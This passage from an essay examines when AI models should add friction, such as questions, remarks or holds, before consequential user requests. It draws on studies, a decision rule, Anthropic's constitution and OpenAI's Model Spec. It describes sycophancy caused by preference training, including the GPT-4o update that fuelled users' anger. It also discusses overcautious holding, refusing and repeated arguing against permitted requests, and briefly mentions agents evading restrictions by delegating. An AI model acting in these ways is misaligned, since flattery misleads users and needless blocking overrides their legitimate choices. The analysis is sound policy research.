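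Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a larger and more practical effect in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld answers, or with only their books and notes. The table compares each AI group with the students who had no AI.

| | Practice grades | Exam grades, with no AI allowed |
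|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that withheld answers | 127% higher | About the same |

Withholding answers therefore prevented a harm but did not produce better exam results than studying without AI. Part of the benefit may have come from the solutions and common mistakes that teachers gave the tutor, which made it more accurate. A developer who relied on students' ratings would have misjudged both tools, because students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

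Friction is easy to justify for a mathematics student who asks for the answer. The student is at school to learn, so what they ask for clearly differs from what they would want on reflection, and an exam can measure whether they learned. A programmer who says "fix the bug this way" usually wants a working program, and an assistant that withheld the fix to teach them something would be wrongly assuming that they wanted to learn.

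Chen and Gero show how much the form of the effort matters. Their participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with each of the six awkward chatbots, with an ordinary chatbot and with no AI. Every awkward version raised their workload, took longer and gave them a stronger sense that the writing was their own. In other respects the designs differed a great deal:

| What the chatbot required | Effect compared with the ordinary chatbot |
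|---|---|
| Answer its questions, because it gives no answers | Recall of one's own text rose from 0.38 to about 0.78 out of 1; took almost 3 minutes longer |
| Write a tentative answer before seeing its reply | Smallest rise in frustration; no gain in recall |
| Write at least 20 words to get back half as many | Largest rise in frustration; took about 3.4 minutes longer |
| Slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds | Almost as frustrating; one participant thought it could only serve to annoy |

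The other two chatbots limited replies to one sentence and made people hold down four keys to read anything. Participants tolerated effort better when they spent it on their own argument than on operating the interface. Some avoided the effort. To reach the 20-word minimum, one padded requests with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier.

On average, all six versions also took longer than writing without AI, and people remembered their unaided text best. Someone who wants to remember what they write and feel that it is their own may be better off without a chatbot than with a deliberately awkward one. The study was small and used short writing exercises, but it suggests judging friction in personal decisions by whether it directs effort at the decision itself. Asking the employee "what do you want to happen once your manager has read this?" directs effort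 at the resignation, while making them type "I UNDERSTAND" only adds typing.

### Do people push back?

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened try to restore it, and often want the forbidden option more. If so, an assistant that tells the saver not to buy the shares could make the purchase more likely. In Miller's counselling trial, clients who faced confrontation resisted more, which partly fits Brehm's theory.

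The chatbot experiments support the worry less than one might expect. If reactance were the usual response to disagreement, people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot in Rathje's experiments should have become more certain of their political views, but on average they became less certain. However, Brehm's theory predicts the strongest reaction when someone withholds what a person has asked for, and these chatbots withheld nothing. Holding an email overnight threatens a user's freedom much more clearly than a sceptical reply does, and the experiments on disagreement can't show how people would respond to the delay.

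Ordinary conversations give some idea of how people respond to obstacles. Shao and colleagues, who use "friction" more broadly to mean any breakdown, found that a vague request and the model's misreading made each other worse in 42% of conversations with friction. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of all conversations with friction, most often by supplying missing content or correcting the misunderstanding. When users challenged the model's reasoning, an AI classifier judged that the friction had led to clarification, refinement or learning in 81.5% of cases.

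People are evidently willing to argue with an assistant, and they often benefit from it. But we can infer little from this about their patience with deliberate friction, because someone correcting a misunderstanding still expects to get what they want. The data also don't cover what happened to users who closed the conversation and went elsewhere. Some users pressed the assistant after a refusal, which looks more like reactance.

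### Warnings that people stop reading

Friction can also fail without annoying anyone, because people get used to it. For example, when doctors prescribe by computer, hospital software warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were reasonable, because the alert didn't apply to the patient. But repeatedly dismissing irrelevant alerts can get doctors into the habit of dismissing alerts without reading them.

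The detector described earlier would create the same problem, because 95 of its 135 flags were false alarms. A user who learns that seven in ten warnings are mistaken has good reason to stop reading them. Each false alarm therefore irritates the user and also makes the next warning less likely to work. In the earlier example, asking a question was worthwhile if the chance of regret exceeded 2%, assuming that the question prevented half of the regretted resignations. If users become so used to such questions that asking prevents only one in ten, the chance of regret has to exceed 9%.

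For assistants that act, approval prompts are the most important form of this problem. A coding agent may ask permission before each command it runs. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So although the rise in automatic approval looks like habituation, at least some users seem to have switched from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in. This is a reason to save prompts for actions the user can't undo, so that a prompt still stands out when someone is about to send a resignation email at midnight.

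Legally required reminders face the same difficulty. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding People They're Talking to Chatbots May Be Ineffective or Even Harmful* (2026) argues that regularly reminding users that a chatbot is not human could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. It is an opinion paper by two researchers, not an experiment, but the laws that require such reminders every few hours don't rest on strong evidence of benefit either.

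An alternative is to add friction only when the user asks for it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which a more conversational chatbot made people more trusting even when its information was badly wrong, while tools for checking its claims helped restore some scepticism. A "check this" button doesn't lose its effect with repetition as a warning does, because nobody has to dismiss it. But the people who most need to check may never press it.

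### People who want validation

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the chatbot that approved of them, and they often described it as objective or fair. People who see it this way may believe they got an outside opinion when the chatbot only repeated their own. If so, their preference for it is not well informed.

Others recognize the flattery and enjoy it anyway. *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* (Caddy, 2026) quotes one such person: "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". An adult who sees through the praise and still wants it after a bad day may well stand by that wish, and then a lecture on self-reflection is unneeded. The same praise becomes a problem when it bears on a decision. The person who cut off their sister may want comfort one day and an honest opinion a few days later, before they return her birthday card.

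An assistant can often comfort a user without judging who was at fault, for example by saying "That sounds exhausting, and I can see why you'd want some distance." This still carries some risk, since Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to hear neutral replies as approval. If the user then writes "so you agree I was right", the assistant should say that it has heard only one side.

Developers can reduce flattery fairly easily. In a Georgia Tech study that Lee describes, De la Rosa and Madisetti ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and a user with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. The commercial question is how many customers a less flattering model would lose. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, because the flattery that harms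 users also brings them back.

The paper's own results are somewhat more encouraging than that. In the live experiment, participants rated their willingness to use the chatbot again only 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale when it was instructed to treat their conduct as morally unacceptable. An assistant that asks one good question should see a smaller drop. But the participants were paid and were stating an intention after a single conversation, and someone who meets disagreement every evening might react quite differently.

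### Who pays for the false alarms

An assistant's needless challenges can fall mostly on a few people. Suppose 100 people each make ten requests, and the assistant wrongly challenges 95 of the 1,000. If these were spread evenly, each person would get about one needless question, which is easy to defend. But the clues that trigger friction, such as a late hour or blunt wording, tend to recur with the same people. If ten of the 100 work nights, they might receive 90 of the 95 false alarms, nine each, while nearly everyone else would receive none. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction wouldn't see this.

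The benefits may also be uneven. Arneson defended paternalism because it helps bad choosers while burdening good ones only slightly. Yet Buçinca and colleagues found that their extra steps most helped people who already enjoy effortful thinking. If this holds for personal decisions, a question such as "have you thought about your reference?" mainly helps people who would have thought about it eventually, and the impulsive employee clicks past it. Friction that doesn't depend on reflection, such as a ten-minute window to cancel an email, may help bad choosers more.

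Mistaken friction can also do the most harm to the people who are most vulnerable. Someone who has left a violent household and asks for reassurance doesn't need to be reminded that there are two sides to every story. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* describes a study in which a general-purpose chatbot became less likely to invite people to keep talking as they disclosed more suicide risk. These people had just confided in the chatbot and got a more distant reply, though a developer may see that reply as caution. If assistants become more guarded as the stakes rise, they should also become more attentive.

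### The trial that is missing

The experiments measured how right people felt they were, what they intended to do, how much they wrote, what they remembered and what they liked. The exam results in Turkey and the follow-up in Britain come closest to outcomes that matter in themselves. None of the experiments tested whether friction before a real, consequential request led to a result that people still endorsed later.

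A trial could do this with an assistant that people already use. Volunteers would agree in advance that the assistant may sometimes respond differently when they request something that is hard to undo, such as a resignation or a large purchase. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four responses: immediate compliance, a one-sentence remark, one question, or a short hold that the user can cancel. The trial would exclude requests that suggest acute danger. Researchers would follow up a week and six months later, as in the study of regret proposed earlier.

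Researchers have to ask people at follow-up whether they regret not acting, as well as whether they regret acting. If they asked only whether people regretted sending an email, an assistant that refused to send it would look perfect, because nobody can regret sending an email that never went out. Someone whom the assistant talked out of resigning may regret staying, and the trial has to count that too.

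The trial would need to be fairly large. If 5% of people who get immediate compliance later wish things had gone differently, and asking a question first halves that share, the trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the question helps only one in five of the people who would otherwise have regrets, each group would need about 6,700. The trial would also have to run for months to show whether people stop reading the questions, learn to word their requests to avoid them, or leave for another assistant. Researchers should report results separately for people who had already made up their minds, since they gain nothing from the friction and still have to put up with it.

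## How a policy on friction could be written down

Developers have to choose a policy before anyone runs such a trial, because people already ask assistants to send resignations and buy shares. A useful starting point is a 1990s method for software that has to choose between acting, asking and staying silent when it is unsure what its user wants.

### When software should act, ask or stay silent

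*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes Lookout, a Microsoft program that read each email as a person opened it and helped them add meetings to their calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the chance that the person wanted this help. Depending on the estimate, Lookout did nothing, asked a question, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

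Horvitz's method gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the highest average value. The values below are invented, but they follow the pattern Horvitz describes, in which asking is better than acting when the person doesn't want help and slightly worse when they do.

| | The person wants an appointment | The person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
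| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the chance that the person wants an appointment is *p*, asking is worth 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) on average, and the same kind of calculation gives the values of the other two options. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 29%, asking is best between 29% and 75%, and acting is best above that. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive if the person is absorbed in other work, and lowering its value from 0.5 to 0.2 to reflect this raises the threshold for acting to 86%.

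Lookout's users could set the two thresholds. Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If the user didn't answer one of Lookout's questions, it disappeared after a while. If Lookout couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

Lookout offered help that nobody had requested, but an assistant told to "send it" already has an instruction, so it complies unless it intervenes. Its mistaken interventions are also worse than Lookout's. An unwanted calendar window is only a nuisance, while wrongly holding a message goes against what the person has just said.

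### A decision rule for friction

The same reasoning gives a rule for friction. Let *p* be the chance that the request is not a considered wish, *r* the chance that friction corrects it, *L* the loss this avoids, and *c* the cost of the friction. Friction is worth adding when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The earlier inequality for misses and false alarms included the inconvenience of friction only for people who meant their request. This one includes it for everyone, since an employee who would regret the email also has to read the remark or wait overnight. The simpler form also makes levels of friction easy to compare, because the best level has the largest net gain, *p* × *r* × *L* − *c*.

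Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the angry employee would regret the email at 30%, and the loss at 100. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

| | *r* | *c* | Net gain at *p* = 0.3 | Better than complying above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line remark | 0.4 | 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 | *p* = 0.05 |
| Hold until morning | 0.9 | 40 | 27 − 40 = −13 | *p* = 0.44 |

Holding the email corrects more than twice as many mistakes as sending it with a remark, but its downside is twenty times as large. Holding is better only when 90*p* − 40 exceeds 40*p* − 2, so *p* must be above 0.76. When *p* is between 0.44 and 0.76, holding the email is better than sending it immediately but worse than sending it with a remark. An assistant that compared holding only with sending immediately would therefore hold too many emails.

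If the assistant has another mild option, the hold may never be the best choice. Suppose a question corrects 60% of mistakes and has a drawback of 5. At *p* = 0.3 it gains 13, slightly more than the remark. Even if the assistant were certain that the employee would regret the email, the question would gain 55 and the hold only 50. A developer should therefore find out how much a well-worded question can achieve before letting an assistant delay anything.

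Reversibility affects the rule through *L*. If the programmer can undo the bug fix next week, the loss is only the work of changing it back, say 3. At the same *p* and *r*, a remark then avoids an expected loss of 0.36, which doesn't justify an interruption with a burden of 2. But a sentence below the finished fix might have a burden of only 0.2, so it is still worth including. The reversibility of the friction itself also matters, because a hold that the employee can cancel with one tap is much less of a burden than one that lasts until eight whatever they do.

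### Autonomy as a limit

From an anti-paternalist's point of view, the rule goes wrong when the stakes are very high. Suppose *L* is 1,000 for the saver who wants to put everything into one company, and the other numbers stay the same. The hold now gains 230 and the remark 118, and the hold is better whenever *p* exceeds about 0.08. An assistant following the rule would hold the order even if it thought there was a 90% chance that the saver meant it.

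Raising *c* to reflect the wrong of interfering doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough loss will outweigh any fixed value of *c*. Someone who agrees with Feinberg would say that the mistake is to weigh the saver's authority against the loss. That authority should determine which options the assistant may consider. In a competent adult's own affairs, the assistant could choose any level up to arguing against the request, but it could not delay or decline. It would then pick the permitted level with the largest net gain.

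Under this cap alone, the assistant could keep arguing until the user gave up, so it should also raise each concern only once and comply when the user confirms. The calculation supports the limit on repetition, because someone who has heard about the reference and still says "send it" is unlikely to change their mind on hearing it again. If *r* falls from 0.4 to 0.02, a second remark prevents an expected loss of at most 0.6 but causes a loss of 2. A new fact can justify a new remark, as when the company's auditor resigns between the saver's first message and the order. The user should be able to confirm in a word or two, because an assistant that demands a convincing reason is judging the choice.

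With the figures above, for every 100 employees who would regret the email, about 233 mean it. Asking a question leaves 40 regretted resignations, and holding the email overnight leaves 10. A developer who chooses the cap therefore accepts 30 more regretted resignations to avoid making 233 people wait overnight for something they had every right to do.

A soft paternalist would reply that the cap applies only to competent adults, and that rage puts a person's competence in doubt. A policy could answer this objection with a narrow exception that lets the assistant hold an action for a few hours if the conversation contains strong evidence of impairment apart from the unwise request itself, the action can't be undone, and the user could still take it after the wait. The exception would cover an employee who says they have been drinking since noon and can't remember what the manager did, but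 not one who is merely furious.

### Where the cap does not apply

The cap doesn't apply to friction that users have set for themselves, such as a rule to hold late emails or a choice to have the assistant act as a coach. It also covers only the user's own affairs. Almost every decision affects somebody else, but an employee's resignation doesn't give the manager a claim on the employee's future, even if it badly inconveniences the manager. A workable test is whether the action would wrong someone or use what belongs to them. If the saver's money is in a joint account, for example, the assistant may refuse to invest the partner's share without the partner's agreement, however carefully the saver has thought about it.

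Children need a different limit, because the argument for the cap depends on adult competence. The assistant may hold back a fourteen-year-old's letter withdrawing from school until a parent or teacher is involved, but it should not automatically tell a parent whom the child describes as dangerous. Assistants often don't know a user's age, which is a harder problem. If they treated every spelling mistake or mention of homework as a sign of childhood, many adults would lose the protection of the cap. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says Claude should take likely age into account but not make unfounded assumptions from inconclusive evidence.

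Friction burdens a person more when they have said "No warnings, please." If that request raises the burden of a remark about the email from 2 to 15, the remark's expected benefit of 12 no longer justifies it. But a policy shouldn't rely on this arithmetic alone, because the saver's much larger possible loss would still justify a warning every time, and the request would have no effect.

A clearer policy would specify that the phrase turns off advice, reminders of familiar risks and suggestions to reconsider. The assistant should still correct factual errors and mention once any material fact the user seems to lack. It should also still preview irreversible actions, unless the user has turned previews off separately, because a preview lets the user catch the assistant's mistakes as well as their own. And it should always respond to signs that someone's life is in danger.

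### What Anthropic has written

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, although Claude may not always live up to it. Amanda Askell, its primary author, told Valentine (*Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, 2026) that it is meant to explain Claude's position in the world and what matters, so that Claude can use good judgement in difficult cases.

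Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life. In its example, which is close to the case of the programmer, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. This applies the first position to a decision that is usually easy to undo.

Anthropic also wants Claude to consider a user's long-term well-being as well as their immediate wants. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. That presumption is strong, but a grave enough danger could outweigh it. Claude would normally help the saver get the shares, though it would have more room to resist than Feinberg would allow.

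Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should simply provide it. That changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. Claude should therefore reply sympathetically to the user who writes about their sister every evening, and perhaps ask who else they have talked to.

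Under Claude's constitution, users can ask Claude for harsh feedback, or ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Anthropic tells Claude to examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. The proposal to let users tighten their own rules immediately but loosen them only after a delay has the same asymmetry. This makes sense when loosening would expose someone to danger, but it is harder to defend for ordinary cautions, because an adult who has heard enough of them shouldn't have to argue to make them stop.

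### What OpenAI has written

OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026 starts from what the user is trying to achieve. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". Supporting human agency, another of the five values, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes, lists helping users understand and decide for themselves as one of the new principles.

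The Model Spec has a rule against treating predicted regret as a decision. In Mowshowitz's summary of the Spec, the model should also check with the user when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection, and it can offer a safer alternative. If the user goes ahead anyway, the model should not substitute its own judgement. This is close to the decision rule with a cap. OpenAI extends the same approach to developers' instructions and its own.

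The Model Spec also sets out who can change a default. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked instructions by authority, from fixed "root" rules through the company's "system" rules to those of developers, then users, and finally "guidelines". Context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. OpenAI made as many defaults as possible guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic. A saver who has brushed off three remarks about risk may have turned them off without saying so if such remarks are a guideline, but would have to say "no warnings" if they are a user-level default.

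This ranking can undo friction that users choose themselves. In the 2025 version, a later instruction generally replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If someone says "stop me if I try to message my ex" on Monday and "ignore that" on Friday, the assistant would normally follow Friday's instruction. Developers also outrank users, so a broker could apparently cancel a pause that the saver had requested. OpenAI gave developers wide latitude, believing that overly restrictive ones will lose customers. That may discourage developers from adding too much friction, but it does little to stop them from removing it, since a broker who removes a pause may gain trades. A rule that protects friction chosen by the user would therefore have to rank above developers' instructions.

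### Examples that are too easy

Mowshowitz finds the new Model Spec broadly similar to the old one, but criticises many of its new examples for having "overdetermined answers". Several principles support the same answer in these cases, so they don't show which principle should take priority when they conflict. For example, if a drunk employee asks an assistant to send an insulting email to the whole company, nearly everyone would want the assistant to ask first, whether because of the employee's condition, the permanence of the email or its effect on colleagues. This gives little guidance on what to do when a sober employee wants to send a rude but truthful message to one manager.

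Pairs of cases that differ in one important fact would be more informative. The pairs below show how this could work under the decision rule with a cap.

| One case | A similar case with a different answer |
|---|---|
| A calm employee with no other job confirms their resignation. The assistant sends it. | The same employee wrongly believes that the firm will owe them three months' pay. The assistant corrects the mistake and asks again. |
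| The saver turned off warnings in January. The assistant shows the order for confirmation and doesn't mention familiar risks. | The saver first says "no warnings" in the excitement of placing the order. The assistant mentions the main risk once and asks for confirmation. |
| The user wants a letter ending contact with their sister. The assistant writes it. | The user wants the letter to say, falsely, that their mother is also cutting contact. The assistant leaves out the false claim. |

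Reasonable people could disagree with some of these answers. In the saver's second case, for instance, an instruction given in excitement counts for less than one given calmly, which some anti-paternalists would reject. Such disagreement is an advantage, because a developer who publishes a disputed answer tells users what to expect and gives critics something specific to challenge.

### Confirmation before an agent acts

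An assistant acting for its user may misunderstand the request, or the user may ask for something they wouldn't want on reflection. A confirmation can catch both mistakes, but only if it shows what is about to happen. If an employee asks the assistant to email a resignation, "Send this resignation to Maria Lopez and copy the whole sales team?" might reveal a recipient the employee had forgotten, which "Proceed?" would not.

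The decision rule also helps decide which actions need a check. Suppose an agent is clearing out a mailbox, the user would reject each action with a probability of 2%, a prompt catches 80% of the actions the user would reject, and answering a prompt counts as a loss of 1. If moving a message to the wrong folder causes a loss of 1, the prompt's expected benefit is 0.016, far less than the loss from answering it. If wrongly deleting a message permanently causes a loss of 100, the expected benefit is 1.6, so the prompt is worthwhile. The agent should sort messages without asking and ask about all the proposed deletions in one list. A single list also gives the user less reason to start approving prompts without reading them.

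Anthropic gives similar advice in Claude's constitution. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is usually when stopping is most likely to be worth the delay.

A confirmation should cover only the action the user saw. If the employee approves an email to one manager and the agent then finds that the address belongs to a mailing list, it has to ask again. An agent also should not treat silence as consent. Lookout could withdraw an unanswered question because it then took no action. An agent's question should time out just as safely, so an unconfirmed resignation should stay a draft. Users can still approve a type of action in advance, such as orders below £50, provided the limits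 are clear.

In October 2026, OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, according to Mowshowitz, so a user can now override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A new root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Without such a rule, an agent might skip a confirmation because it wrongly concluded that the manager and the resignation were fictional.

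The new Model Spec also forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating. So an agent that needs approval to send an email may not ask another agent to send it without that approval.

### Rules or judgement

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, which consists mainly of rules of action, with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the gap may have widened, but the two companies have moved closer in one respect. When OpenAI announced the new version of the Model Spec, it said that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and Anthropic keeps a short list of things Claude must never do.

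Rules make an assistant's behavior easier to predict and check. If a developer publishes the rule "ask before sending an email that can't be recalled", a user knows what will happen and can tell when the assistant breaks it. Rules are also harder to argue away, which matters when an angry user insists that this email is a special case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) justifies a written framework on the grounds that people should be able to understand how AI behaves and help shape it. They can't easily do that if the policy exists only as a model's judgment.

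People who write rules can't foresee every case. A rule to question every resignation letter written after ten at night would burden a nurse who works nights and miss an employee who writes one in anger at noon. Anthropic gives this kind of failure as a reason to rely mostly on Claude's judgement, and it explains its reasoning so that Claude can apply it to cases nobody anticipated.

Judgement has a particular weakness in decisions about friction, because the assistant has to estimate *p*, *r* and *L*, and errors in the three multiply. In the email example, the expected benefit of a remark was 12. Doubling each estimate raises it to 96, while halving each lowers it to 1.5, which is too little to justify making the remark. An assistant that dislikes a choice can also exaggerate the loss to reach the answer it prefers, much as critics of the sliding scale accuse doctors of doing.

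It is therefore better for developers to use the calculation when they write the policy than to have the assistant repeat it for every request. Horvitz noted that a system doesn't need to compute expected values, since designers or users can set its thresholds directly. Developers can write fixed rules based on facts that an assistant can usually check, such as whether an action is reversible, whether the user has confirmed it, and whether the user has asked for friction or for none. The cap should also be a fixed rule, because it limits the harm when the assistant's estimates are wrong.

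Within those rules, the assistant still has to judge whether a fact is likely to be new to the user, whether a question would help more than a remark, and how to word either one. No rule can list every fact that might matter to someone who is about to resign. But if the assistant judges badly here, the employee gets an unnecessary question and can still send the resignation email.

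## How a policy on friction could be trained

A model has to learn a policy on friction in training, but the most common kind of training discourages friction because it rewards replies that people like as soon as they read them. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, though few of them were studying situations such as resignations or family quarrels.

### How preference training discourages friction

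OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on ideal replies written by people or other models. Then it gives the model prompts, scores the replies, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

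Preference training gets one of these signals from comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Raters can't judge every reply, so the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. A common version gives replies A and B the scores *a* and *b*, so that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose reply A sends the midnight email and reply B asks what the employee wants to happen next. If 60% of raters prefer A, its score is about 0.4 higher. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. In theory, this multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((*a* − *b*)/β), where *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. If β is 0.1 and the assistant started out choosing each reply half the time, it ends up asking the question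 in fewer than 2% of cases. A modest majority can therefore nearly eliminate the reply that the minority preferred. Real training rarely goes this far, because developers stop earlier and mix in other signals.

The timing of the ratings further biases them against friction. The employee notices the nuisance of a question immediately, but any regret about the email comes the next morning, after the rater has chosen. The rating therefore reflects all of the nuisance of friction but little of its benefit. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that immediate ratings reward a model for making people unrealistically optimistic about what will happen next.

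### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. These behaviours would have made it a bad assistant for someone deciding at midnight whether to resign.

The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the case is weaker evidence against thumbs-up ratings in particular than people often assume.

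OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same kind of approval OpenAI had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial were happy.

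By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user ratings look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also pointed out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all, which is an argument for letting users choose how much friction they get.

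### Where the pressure to agree comes from

Sycophancy would be simple to explain if raters generally rewarded flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using three public collections of human preferences. An AI grader judged how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

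| Who chose between the replies | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers imagining they had made the request (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Users of a public site for comparing models (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where the user is right. Still, excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60% in the email example. Training could turn that into a much stronger habit of agreeing, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these preferences, so they can't say whether it does.

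The last column is the most relevant to someone who writes "just tell me I was right to cut off my sister". When a moral or personal claim was wrong, users who compared models on a public site strongly preferred validation, while the international annotators slightly preferred the opposite. Developers can therefore change how much a model pushes back by changing who rates it and what they ask raters to judge.

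Developers also use AI models as raters, which creates another source of pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these instructions explicitly rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value. For all 20 values, the model trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained to favour its opposite, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause this problem. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

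The largest effect came after training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The users and profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't measure how often real assistants flatter people.

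This complicates the idea of letting users set friction in advance. An assistant has to remember "stop me if I try to message my ex", but whatever else it remembers about that user may make it more likely to agree with them. A developer could store requests about friction separately and leave the rest of the profile out when the user asks for a verdict. The models also agreed more with users who signalled that they didn't want to be challenged. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of these users' messages, compared with 14% of messages from users who welcomed being challenged.

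### Rating a reply after its consequences

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a reply by how well things turn out for the user. The *foresight value* is the outcome the evaluator expects after reading the reply. The *hindsight value* is the outcome predicted by a separate model of the world that isn't given the reply. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by falsely promising that a television has 8K resolution, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value because the promise can't change the television.

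Their method, hindsight simulation, has a language model play the user, make a decision based on the chatbot's advice and learn how it turned out. The evaluator compares the replies only after that. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training on each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the details of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

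When Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on immediate ratings instead, simulated customers became more satisfied, but their purchases got worse. They then had 200 people each shop with one of the two kinds of chatbot.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
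| Average score of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Ratings at the end of the conversation barely differed between the two chatbots, even though one led to almost three times as much regret.

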